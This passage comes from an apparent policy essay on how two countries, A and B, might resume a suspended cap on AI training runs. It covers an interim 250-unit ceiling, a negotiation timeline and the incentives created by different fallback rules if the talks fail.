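After a nine-month suspension, A and B could resume warnings at once, exchange declarations within a month, and then take another two months to agree on a new cap. In the meantime, neither would start a run larger than 250 units, the size of the largest run either had completed before the counting date. This ceiling would at least stop each side from using the negotiations to pull further ahead. The periods are suggestions, and no past case tests them.

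They would also have to decide beforehand what happens if they cannot agree within the two months. If the old cap returned automatically, A could stall, knowing that B could not match A's best model under that cap. If the 250-unit ceiling stayed in place, B could catch up, which would give A a reason to negotiate a lower cap before B did. The second rule is more likely to produce an agreement, but if the talks failed, both countries could end up with models that the original cap was meant to prevent.
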